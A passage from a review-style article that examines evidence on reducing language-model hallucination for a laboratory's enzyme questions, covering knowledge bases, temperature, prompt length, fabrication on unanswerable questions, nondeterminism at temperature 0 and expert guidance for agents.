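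It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues credit the knowledge component with raising the licensing-exam score from 55.8% to 82.7%. But in another of their comparisons, those are the scores of plain ChatGPT and the complete DrugGPT system, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge. They also tested DrugGPT with 1% to 100% of its knowledge base, which is more informative because the rest of the system stayed the same. Scores rose as the knowledge base grew. On drug effects and interactions, DrugGPT was about level with GPT-4 when it had a tenth of the knowledge base and ahead when it had all of it. None of the component tests removed only the knowledge-consistency instruction, so its own effect is unknown.

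Two medical experts also compared 100 sets of discharge instructions without knowing which system had written them. They judged DrugGPT's version more factual in 47% of comparisons and that of GPT-4, which lacked the knowledge base, more factual in 33%. The rest were ties.

The researchers used the temperature of 0.1 mentioned in the paper to scale the similarity between diseases and drugs when building the knowledge graph, not to control sampling. Their formula for text generation describes greedy decoding, yet they ran the system several times to average out its randomness.

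### Heart-rhythm reports from guideline excerpts

The system that Huh and colleagues built to write heart-rhythm reports is closer to the laboratory's case because it combines domain text with measurements. The data are pulse recordings taken during surgery with a light sensor on the finger, at a hospital in Seoul. A separate neural network first classifies each short segment as normal or as one of three rhythm disorders. Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model, then receives this label, the heart-rate statistics, a picture of the waveform and the patient's clinical details. The prompt also includes the statistics on similar patients and the guideline excerpts from the European Society of Cardiology. It bans outside information, requires fixed headings and allows the model to cite only the supplied guideline statements. An optional second prompt checks the report for contradictions with the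 evidence.

The headline accuracy of 91% is for the neural network, measured on 386 segments from five patients. Cardiologists did not formally evaluate the written reports, which the researchers name as a limitation. They plan a blinded review that would measure agreement and sort errors into categories.

This gap matters because the classifier's mistakes become part of the supplied evidence. About a quarter of the segments it labelled atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, had a different rhythm, usually a merely slow one. A language model that follows its instructions could then explain atrial fibrillation to the clinician, with correct quotations from the guidelines. The report would be faithful to the prompt but factually wrong, like the sentence about 20 mM calcium. The second prompt might not reveal the error, since the report would agree with the label.

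The statistics on similar patients can also look more reliable than they are. In one example report, atrial fibrillation was a significant outcome in 45.6% of similar instances, but the training data behind such figures came from only 22 patients.

### Checking numbers at the bedside

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a system with a mechanical check that the heart-rhythm system lacks. The system uses a language model at a temperature of 0.2 to turn bedside sensor data into a three-sentence summary. The prompt contains every number the summary should mention and an instruction to introduce nothing else. A filter rejects any summary with a number it can't trace to the prompt. A second check rejects summaries that don't have the required form, and the system then uses a fallback.

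The paper notes that the filter "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". In the laboratory's case, it would catch the invented pH of 8.0 but pass the claim that V4 has 74 units of activity at 60 °C, because 74 is in the table. It would also reject the right answer to the laboratory's main question, that V2 keeps 76% of its activity, because 76 appears nowhere in the prompt. To use such a filter, a laboratory would first have to calculate the percentages with ordinary software and add them to the table. That would probably be worth doing anyway, since the model would no longer have to do the arithmetic.

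The system does no retrieval, and its developers say they left out one safeguard, a web search to check clinical statements. This check reportedly cut the hallucination rate of an earlier system, MedROAD V2, from about 10% to about 3%, but responses took three to five times as long.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A knowledge base made from papers can't include what experts know but have never published. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, propose asking an expert for decision rules and giving them to the model. Their main example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant.

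The difficulty is the number of cases, since twenty yes/no factors give more than a million combinations. Kovalerchuk and Fegley reduce the number the expert must judge by assuming that improving one factor never makes the decision worse. Suppose three factors matter: whether the team understands the call for proposals, whether it has the resources, and whether its idea is innovative. If the expert would continue with the innovative idea alone, the three combinations that add understanding, resources or both must also be acceptable, so one answer settles four of the eight cases.

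The assumption suits grant applications better than enzymes. In the laboratory's summaries, 20 mM calcium slowed the loss of enzyme activity, but more calcium is not necessarily better. The paper limits the method to decisions where the assumption is plausible.

It also shows why a low error rate can be misleading. Suppose an expert would accept only 4 of 1,024 possible combinations of ten factors. A model that rejects everything is wrong in 0.4% of cases, yet it misses every acceptable one. Kovalerchuk and Fegley calculate their error rates in a similar way, by comparing an expert's rule with rules a model might plausibly guess. These rates show how bad a mismatch could be, but not how often models make such mistakes in practice.

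### Where the low-temperature habit comes from

The developers of the heart-rhythm and bedside systems chose a low temperature to get consistent text. Two very different studies of biomedical text show that there can be little evidence for this choice.

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked GPT-4 and four other models what groups of genes have in common. They set the temperature to 0, citing earlier work for the view that lower values give more reproducible and reliable responses. They considered the effect of temperature outside the scope of their study. When they repeated queries at 0, the answers were equivalent in content, but the wording ranged from nearly identical to considerably different.

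The prompt in this study contained no knowledge base, only one example of a finished analysis and an instruction to rely on "prior knowledge available in your training data", so the study helps show what low temperature achieves by itself. Four scientists checked 403 sentences from 20 of GPT-4's analyses and found support in the literature for 354 (88%). Of the other 49 sentences, 15 gave a gene the wrong kind of function and 34 were speculation. An average analysis had two or three sentences that the reviewers couldn't verify, although they spent only about ten minutes looking for evidence before giving up. Newer models may well do better, but nobody can credit a knowledge base with preventing errors without comparing it with a baseline like this one.

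The prompt also let the model abstain by naming a group "System of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of zero. GPT-4 did this for 87% of the groups that Hu and colleagues assembled at random. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct, with the same prompt and temperature, were often confident about random groups. How well an instruction to write "not stated" works may depend just as much on the model.

*Clinical Text Summarization* did test temperature, in the comparison on GPT-3.5 that led the researchers to use 0.1 for every model. They measured how similar the model's summaries were to ones written by people, on scales from 0 to 100:

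| Temperature | Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) | Shared medical concepts (MEDCON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.1 | 89.6 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 27.1 | 89.7 | 27.5 |
| 0.9 | 25.4 | 89.3 | 25.3 |

Scores at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 differ by a point or less, and 0.5 does slightly better on one of the three measures. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model that it was an expert medical professional had a larger effect, raising the score for shared medical concepts from 30.7 to 35.5.

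None of these measures counts hallucinations, and they correlate only weakly (about 0.2) with physicians' opinions of a summary. The paper describes the low temperature as an intuitive choice given the aversion to hallucination, and leaves a systematic study of temperature to future work. In its main experiment, ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with human ones and judged GPT-4's equally good in 45% of cases and better in 36%. GPT-4 ran only at a temperature of 0.1 in this experiment, and its prompts also contained examples of good summaries, so the result can't show what the temperature contributed.

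### Weaknesses in the design of case reports

The five studies with the fullest accounts of their evaluation made the following comparisons:

| Study | Compared with | What else differed | Human check of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* | Four standard prompts | Role, worked reasoning, majority vote | None reported; a model judge graded verbal answers |
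| Zhou and colleagues | Models without the knowledge base | Model, question analysis, instructions | Two experts, 100 samples |
| Huh and colleagues | No other version of the reports | Not applicable | No formal evaluation |
| Hu and colleagues | Other models and a standard statistical method | Model or method; no knowledge base | Four scientists, 403 sentences |
| *Clinical Text Summarization* | Human summaries | Author of the summary | Ten physicians, 100 inputs per task |

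Most of these designs change several things at once. If the laboratory moved from a bare question at the default temperature to ten summaries, strict instructions and a temperature of 0.1, and the answers improved, it wouldn't know which change had helped. It could find out by running the same questions with and without the summaries at each temperature, keeping the instructions as similar as possible. With fifty questions, these four conditions would produce 200 answers, which would take a few hours to check.

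A test without the knowledge base is the condition most often missing from case reports. The model may already know the answer, in which case a correct response is not evidence that the summaries helped. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026) included this condition. The average hallucination score was 2.3 without added knowledge and 1.2 to 1.4 for the versions with it.

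Another weakness is checking too few outputs. If a check of n independent outputs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 26% for 10 outputs, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. Sentences from the same output often share a mistake, so checking 100 sentences from five reports gives weaker evidence than checking one sentence from each of 100 reports.

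*Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* (2025) describes a stronger check, in which researchers sampled the conclusions that a model had extracted from papers and found no fabricated ones. They put the hallucination rate for this step below 0.5% with more than 95% confidence, which by the formula above requires about 600 outputs without an error. The pipeline did worse at extracting numerical data, where the typical error was a correct number with the wrong unit or definition. A check that only looked for each number in the source would have missed those errors. The researchers suggest continued pretraining on domain material as a remedy.

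## Controlled experiments on temperature and prompt length

The case reports changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a low temperature. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, varied the temperature and the length of the prompt separately. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The prompts were about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens long. All 35 models ran at the shortest length, but only 26 ran at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, because the others don't support prompts that long.

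Even the shortest of these prompts is eight times as long as the laboratory's ten summaries, which total about 4,000 tokens. If the staff used the full papers instead, at perhaps 7,500 words each, the prompt would be about 100,000 tokens. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the risks of using full papers than to the staff's current prompt.

### Questions without an answer

Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents. Because the facts are invented, the models can't have learned them in training. The database also determines the right answer to every question, so a program can mark the answers without a model judge. Many tests of this kind start with existing documents instead, and people or a model judge decide which answers are right.

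Some questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others require the model to combine facts from several, for example by counting, adding or comparing. The rest ask for either an entity that none of the documents mention or a detail that one particular document leaves out. For the laboratory, examples would be a question about the activity of a variant V9, which doesn't exist, or about the pH of the assay.

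The fabrication rate is the model's error rate on these unanswerable questions, not the share of fabrications among all its answers. If one in 20 of the laboratory's questions had no answer in the summaries or the table, a fabrication rate of 25% would mean one fabrication in every 80 answers.

### Fabrication in longer prompts

At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, had a fabrication rate of 1.19%. Six others were between 3% and 8%, and the median was about 25%. These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across all the temperatures and hardware it ran on. The table gives best-case rates for some of the models at all three lengths. A dash means the model did not run at that length.

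| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

Taking the lowest of several rates makes a model look slightly better than it is. GLM 4.5's rates at temperature 0 were 1.59% on one type of hardware and 1.88% on another. Most of the published rates at 32,000 tokens are consistent with 1,008 unanswerable questions per setting across all eight runs. If so, the difference between 1.19% and 1.88% is seven answers.

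Increasing the prompt length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the rate for 19 of the 26 models, and increasing it to 200,000 raised the rate for all 11 models that could run at that length. All 11 had rates of at least 10% at 200,000 tokens. They did not include any of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, so a lower rate at 200,000 may be possible.

Tests with short prompts are a poor guide to how models perform with long ones. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had the same fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 GLM 4.6 fabricated almost seven times as often. Newer or larger models don't always fabricate less. GLM 4.7 fabricated much more often than GLM 4.5 at 32,000 tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fabricated more often than the 8-billion-parameter version, which had a rate of 40%. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than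 its size, but the difference between GLM 4.5 and GLM 4.7 suggests that family isn't a reliable guide either.

Long prompts also made the models worse at questions that do have answers. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It fell by an average of 23.9 points among the 11 models from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most on questions that combine several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of these right at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000, though it still found 82% of single facts at 200,000. The laboratory's question about the most heat-resistant variant also requires a model to combine documents, in this case the table and a summary.

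These results favour short summaries over full papers, but Roig did not compare the two. A summary can also leave out information needed to answer a question. If it omits an assay's pH, for example, the model may make one up when asked. The staff should therefore write the summaries with their likely questions in mind.

### Finding facts and inventing them

Roig found that models that are good at finding facts in documents can still be bad at noticing when a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found 91% and 90% of single facts at their best settings, but GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate was 3% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 50%. Llama 4 Maverick found 97% of the facts and still fabricated answers to 28% of the unanswerable questions.

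Roig suspects that the developers of the better models trained them specifically to resist fabrication, but the experiment can't confirm this. The idea fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess when training rewards guessing.

A laboratory that tests its prompt only with questions the summaries answer could not distinguish GLM 4.5 Air from Llama 3.1 70B. It should also ask about variants, conditions and measurements that are not in the prompt. Twenty such questions would be enough to expose a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which would fabricate about ten of the answers, but too few to distinguish a fabrication rate of 3% from one of 7%.

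### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

Temperature had a much smaller effect on accuracy than the choice of model. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. A few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were more sensitive, with a difference of 7.9 points. Temperature could also matter more for questions that combine documents, changing one model's accuracy by up to 10.6 points at 32,000 tokens, though the best setting varied from model to model.

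Roig also concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, which would make the usual advice to use temperature 0 harmful. The evidence is a count of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. For each one, Roig recorded whether temperature 0 or one of the three higher settings gave the best result:

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher setting best |
|---|---|---|
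| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Combining documents | 51 | 39 |
| Finding single facts | 42 | 48 |
| Lowest fabrication | 42 | 48 |
| Expected if temperature had no effect | 22 or 23 | 67 or 68 |

Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 cases (47%), and one of the three higher settings did in the other 48 (53%). If temperature made no difference and each of the four settings were equally likely to come out best, temperature 0 would do so in 25% of cases. It did so almost twice as often, which is weak evidence in favour of temperature 0.

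The count also combines three settings, but someone moving away from 0 has to pick one, such as 0.7. That setting can have beaten 0 in at most 48 of the 90 cases, because 0 was the best in the rest. Unless the same setting won nearly every time, its true figure is lower, and probably below half.

The evidence for temperature 0 isn't strong either. Many of the 90 cases are the same model at another length or on other hardware, so they aren't independent. Counting wins also ignores how large they are, and Roig notes that the differences in fabrication are often small. Some are probably noise. When Roig ran Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 on two servers of the same type, its fabrication rate was 24.0% on one and 21.6% on the other. A 2-point gap between temperatures could easily arise the same way.

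A fairer test would compare temperature 0 with one other setting at a time, so that each would win half the comparisons by chance. The paper gives the necessary figures for only a few models. For DeepSeek V3.1 at 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1, contrary to the general claim. At 32,000 tokens, the rate also rose with temperature on one of the two types of hardware.

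### Endless repetition

The case against temperature 0 is stronger for another failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum answer length. Once the model has written the same phrase a few times, the most likely next token may be the one that starts the phrase again, and greedy decoding will keep choosing it. At a higher temperature, the model will sooner or later pick a different token.

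Roig counted answers that hit the length limit, which is a reasonable sign of such loops, although an ordinary answer can also run too long. These are some of the models with the highest rates:

| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
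| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Roig emphasises that GLM 4.7 had 48 times as many of these failures at temperature 0 as at 1, but the ratio is large mainly because there were almost none at 1. About one answer in 40 failed this way at temperature 0. The trend is still much more convincing than the one for fabrication, because the failure rate fell with each increase in temperature for eight of the ten most affected models.

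At 32,000 tokens, most models produced few or no loops at any temperature. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between accuracy and avoiding loops, but a laboratory with a 4,000-token prompt has little reason to worry about them. Loops are also easy to notice, unlike a fabricated pH value.

Roig's results have several limits. The documents are English texts made from templates, which probably makes them more uniform than research papers. All the models were available by the end of 2025, and none was a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Roig tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, so the results don't directly cover the laboratory's setting of 0.1. Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, and developed the test method. Nobody has yet repeated the findings with a different method. Generative AI drafted most of the paper's text and created all its tables, which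 people then reviewed. The tables still contain at least one inconsistency, giving fabrication rates of both 1.88% and 1.29% for GLM 4.5 at its most accurate setting.

### Two tests in which temperature hardly mattered

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, also tested closed models, but gave them no documents. They asked questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and followed each question with two more on the same subject. In the first three fields, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A model judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions.

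Changing the temperature had almost no effect on the average hallucination rate:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | – | 59.6% |

The results for single fields varied a little more, with no clear trend. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 67.7% at temperature 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. The judge agreed with human readers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and there is no obvious reason why its errors would hide an effect of temperature.

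The rates are this high because Fan and colleagues chose questions that need obscure details. If a model doesn't know what a paper found, lowering the temperature only makes it choose its most likely guess. Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, about 75 times the change from temperature. Web search isn't the same as a knowledge base in the prompt, but both give the model the relevant text.

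The other test put false information in the prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that doesn't exist. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Under standard settings, this happened in 66% of cases across the six models.

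A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered their rate to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best model tested but now an old one, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations. The experiment could have missed a small effect of temperature, though it was large enough to detect the effect of the prompt.

The planted details, like the mistyped 20 mM calcium in the laboratory's summary 7, are errors in the prompt that a low temperature can't correct. The laboratory can't rely on a mitigating prompt alone either, because models given one still accepted the invented detail in 44% of cases.

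Omar and colleagues also varied the length of the cases without changing their medical content. The short versions led to slightly more hallucinations than the long ones, whereas longer prompts usually did worse in Roig's experiment. These results don't conflict, because the two versions of a case differ far less in length than a short patient case and a 128,000-token collection of documents do.

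### Two tests in which temperature mattered

In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) asked models to improve 25 invented résumés for particular job advertisements. The task is similar to the laboratory's because the model must use the supplied facts and add none of its own. The advertisements made mistakes more likely. One asked for experience with both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which could lead a model to add Microsoft products to the résumé of someone who had only used Amazon's.

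With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, Indukuri and Agrawal compared the plain task with a version that had several safeguards. These included instructions in the prompt, programs that undid certain changes and a second model that reviewed the result. Temperature had opposite effects in the two versions:

| Errors per résumé | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
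| With safeguards | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The theory predicts this pattern. Without safeguards, the advertisement probably makes an unwanted product name the most likely continuation, and greedy decoding selects it every time. At a higher temperature, the model occasionally writes something else. With safeguards, the most likely continuation more often follows the instructions, so a higher temperature adds errors.

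The numbers are too small and variable to establish the pattern. Without safeguards, the standard deviation of errors per résumé was larger than the average at every temperature, because a few résumés had many errors. With safeguards, the increase from 0.12 to 0.24 means six errors instead of three in 25 résumés. The same program removed unwanted cloud services and counted them, so the count for this error could only be zero when the safeguards were on.

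In the most informative errors, the model gave someone experience with a technology that didn't exist at the time. A separate program counted these errors. With safeguards, they rose from one at temperature 0 to four at temperature 1, though this difference could be due to chance. Without safeguards, they stayed at seven or eight. In one case, the model wrote at temperature 1 that a bank analyst had used vector databases in a job that ended in 2019, several years before they became common. At temperature 0, it followed the instruction about dates.

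With the instructions but no other safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano made no detected errors on 25 résumés at temperature 0, but a sample this small is compatible with errors in up to 11% of résumés. Indukuri and Agrawal write that instructions alone become less reliable at higher temperatures and with weaker models, but they did not test instructions alone at any other temperature or on any other model.

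Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, found a clearer advantage for low temperature. They gave Llama-3.1-8B molecular structures written as strings of characters and asked it to describe them in words. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the descriptions became less factual. They measured factuality by agreement with descriptions from MolT5, a model trained on molecules and their descriptions, so some of the disagreements may have been MolT5's own mistakes.

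Yuan and colleagues then used the descriptions to predict properties such as toxicity. Changing the temperature changed the results by less than 3 percentage points, and the best results came at 0.1 and 0.5. These results are weak evidence of whether the descriptions were true. False descriptions sometimes improved the predictions, and without any description Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7, while random guessing would score 50.

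*Clinical Text Summarization* also found its small advantage for low temperature by measuring similarity to a reference text. Higher temperatures tend to make wording less predictable, which can lower the similarity score even when the facts stay the same.

### Why the results differ

The experiments put different material in the prompt and counted different errors:

| Study | Material in the prompt | Error counted | Effect of a lower temperature |
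|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Long collections of documents | Fabrication | Small, direction depends on the model |
| Fan and colleagues | Questions without documents | Claims that the cited source doesn't support | Almost none |
| Omar and colleagues | Patient cases with a false detail | Elaborating on the false detail | No significant effect |
| Indukuri and Agrawal, no safeguards | Résumé and job advertisement | Invented, changed or lost content | Possibly more errors |
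| Indukuri and Agrawal, safeguards | The same, with instructions and checks | The same | Possibly fewer errors |
| Yuan and colleagues | Structure of a molecule | Disagreement with another model's description | Fewer errors |

Most of this fits the rule that low temperature favours whichever answer is already most likely. If that answer is right for some questions and wrong for others, the gains and losses can cancel out, so temperature can strongly affect individual answers without changing the overall error rate.

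The direction of the effect can also differ between two models that look identical at temperature 0. Suppose that each model gets 100 unanswerable questions. For 75 of them, the likeliest response is "not stated", and for the other 25 it is an invented answer. At temperature 0, both models therefore have a fabrication rate of 25%. At temperature 1, the result depends on how far ahead the likeliest responses are:

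| Chance of an invented answer at temperature 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On the 75 questions where "not stated" leads | 20% | 5% |
| On the 25 questions where an invented answer leads | 80% | 60% |
| Fabrication rate at temperature 1 | 35% | 19% |
| Fabrication rate at temperature 0 | 25% | 25% |

A low temperature helps model A, which is often right to abstain but not very sure of it. It harms model B, which is nearly certain when it abstains and less certain when it invents. Real models probably include both types, which would explain why no single temperature was best for all the models Roig tested. So a laboratory can't take the best temperature from a study of another model. It would have to try two or three temperatures on its own questions, including some unanswerable ones, and would need many questions to detect a difference of 2 points.

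### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different answers at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no chance and should always give the same one. Hu and colleagues saw the wording change between repeated queries about gene sets, and Roig measured different fabrication rates on two servers of the same type.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

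This matters because a server does not always add the numbers in the same order. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the model's scores. The answer a laboratory gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time.

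The usual calculation in a language model seldom contains a step whose result depends on which parallel processor finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejected researchers' common explanation that a model's output varies because processors finish in an unpredictable order.

Such tiny differences usually leave the likeliest token unchanged. But when two tokens are almost tied, their order can flip, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. A long answer contains hundreds of tokens, so this has many chances to happen. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells models for editing code, 1,000 identical runs in the Thinking Machines experiment produced 80 different outputs. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all the outputs matched, with an overhead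 of about 34%. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own server could make the same change, but customers of a commercial service can't change the software.

At temperature 0 and 32,000 tokens, Roig measured a fabrication rate of 6.35% for DeepSeek V3.1 on Nvidia hardware and 14.38% on AMD hardware. Because no other model showed such a gap, Roig suspects that the cause was the software that runs the models, which was about two months older on the AMD servers. If that is right, the software version mattered more for this model than any change in temperature. Recording the model version, provider and date as well as the temperature would make an analysis easier to repeat.

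### Models without a temperature setting

Users can no longer choose a low temperature for many of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models reject the setting, and some GPT-5 models accept it only with reasoning switched off. Fan and colleagues used the default for all their GPT models because they could not configure it. They also left Gemini 3 at its default of 1, on Google's advice. Google warns that lower values can cause loops or worse results, particularly in mathematics and complex reasoning, because it optimised the model's reasoning for the default. Roig found the same kind of looping in open-weight models at temperature 0.

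Users who run open-weight models themselves can still set any temperature. The most detailed results on temperature therefore come from these models, while many people use closed models that no longer offer the choice. The rules on setting temperature also change from one release to the next, so a laboratory should check the provider's current documentation before writing a temperature of 0.1 into its protocol.

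One advantage of a fixed default temperature of 1 is that repeated runs are more likely to disagree than at 0.1 when the model is uncertain, as in the earlier choice between magnesium and calcium. The staff can then see which answers they have to check. They will still miss errors that the model makes with high certainty.

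## Controlled experiments on the content of the supplied knowledge

Temperature made little difference in most of the experiments above, but relevant text in the prompt sometimes made a large difference. Several research teams have therefore varied the text instead, comparing expert guidance with no guidance, and relevant text with irrelevant, incomplete or false text.

### Expert guidance and task success

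*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs, on 87 professional tasks. The agents attempted each task with and without a folder of expert guidance on that type of problem. The folders hold written instructions, and some also hold example code or reference material. The study covered 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three attempts at each task in each condition. Programs checked the results, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgement.

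With guidance, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The best combination, which used GPT-5.5, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, so guidance also helped a model that was already good at the tasks. The gain was largest in natural science (42.0% to 70.8%) and smallest in mathematics (45.7% to 55.4%). Li and colleagues think guidance helps most where the training data contain little about the procedure, which is also the laboratory's reason for writing summaries about an obscure enzyme.

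One task was to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without guidance, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts succeeded. With guidance that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, 68.5% succeeded.

SkillsBench measures whether the finished work passes its tests, not how often the agent hallucinates. An agent can fail because it saved a file in the wrong format, or pass despite an invented sentence that no test checks. The guidance also mostly explains how to do something, while the laboratory's summaries report other people's findings. The result therefore supports the general idea of supplying expert text, but it doesn't show how many false statements ten summaries would prevent.

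The gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most users would get. The reviewers rejected proposed tasks if guidance made no measurable difference, so the average covers tasks chosen partly for showing an effect. The guidance was also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for publicly shared guidance in general.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, add that the guidance fits the tasks too closely. A similar flood task came with three guides. One explained how to download water levels, another gave the address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contained code for counting flood days. Together they almost give the solution. Li and colleagues had banned task-specific answers and checked for them, but several general guides can still combine into one. The laboratory could likewise overestimate how well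 its prompt works if it tests only questions that the staff had in mind when they wrote the summaries. Someone who hasn't read the summaries should write some of the test questions.

Li and colleagues list the temperature as 0 for every run, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 presumably ran at their default. Either way, the experiment can't show whether guidance works better at one temperature than another.

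### When guidance made results worse

The success rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts in each condition, so chance could explain many of these losses. The ten tasks that benefited most gained 67 points on average.

Li and colleagues also read the agents' work on the tasks where performance got worse, which gives better reason to think some of the harm was real. In some cases the guidance recommended an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. In others it replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen by itself, or required a tool that the agent couldn't get to run properly. The guides tended to present one correct procedure without saying when it applies.

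A literature summary can have the same fault. Summary 7 states that calcium slowed the enzyme's loss of activity at 60 °C. If the study used a single variant and the summary leaves that out, nothing in the summary would keep the model from applying the finding to V1 to V4. The staff should record the conditions of each study along with its result.

### Short and long guidance

Agents gained more from short guidance than from long:

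| Guidance supplied | Gain in points | Success rate without and with guidance | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | from 37.6% to 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard length | 21.5 | from 19.8% to 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | from 39.3% to 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | from 39.3% to 40.0% | 5 |

The gains followed a similar pattern when grouped by number of guides. Scores rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one guide, 19.0 on those with two or three, and 10.1 on those with four or more.

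These comparisons are weaker than the main one because each length of guidance was tested on different tasks. Experts may write more about tasks that are harder to explain, and the comprehensive group has only five tasks. The software may also have put long guidance at a disadvantage, because it kept only about 8,000 tokens of the conversation and dropped the oldest parts first. Still, the pattern agrees with Roig's finding that fabrication usually rises with the length of the prompt. The laboratory's ten summaries of 300 words are closer to the short guides than to the exhaustive ones.

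### Guidance that a model wrote for itself

Having a model write the summaries could save time. Li and colleagues tested this with three models. Each model wrote guidance for a task in one session, without solving it, and then attempted the task with that guidance in a second session.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance by experts | Guidance by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
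| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

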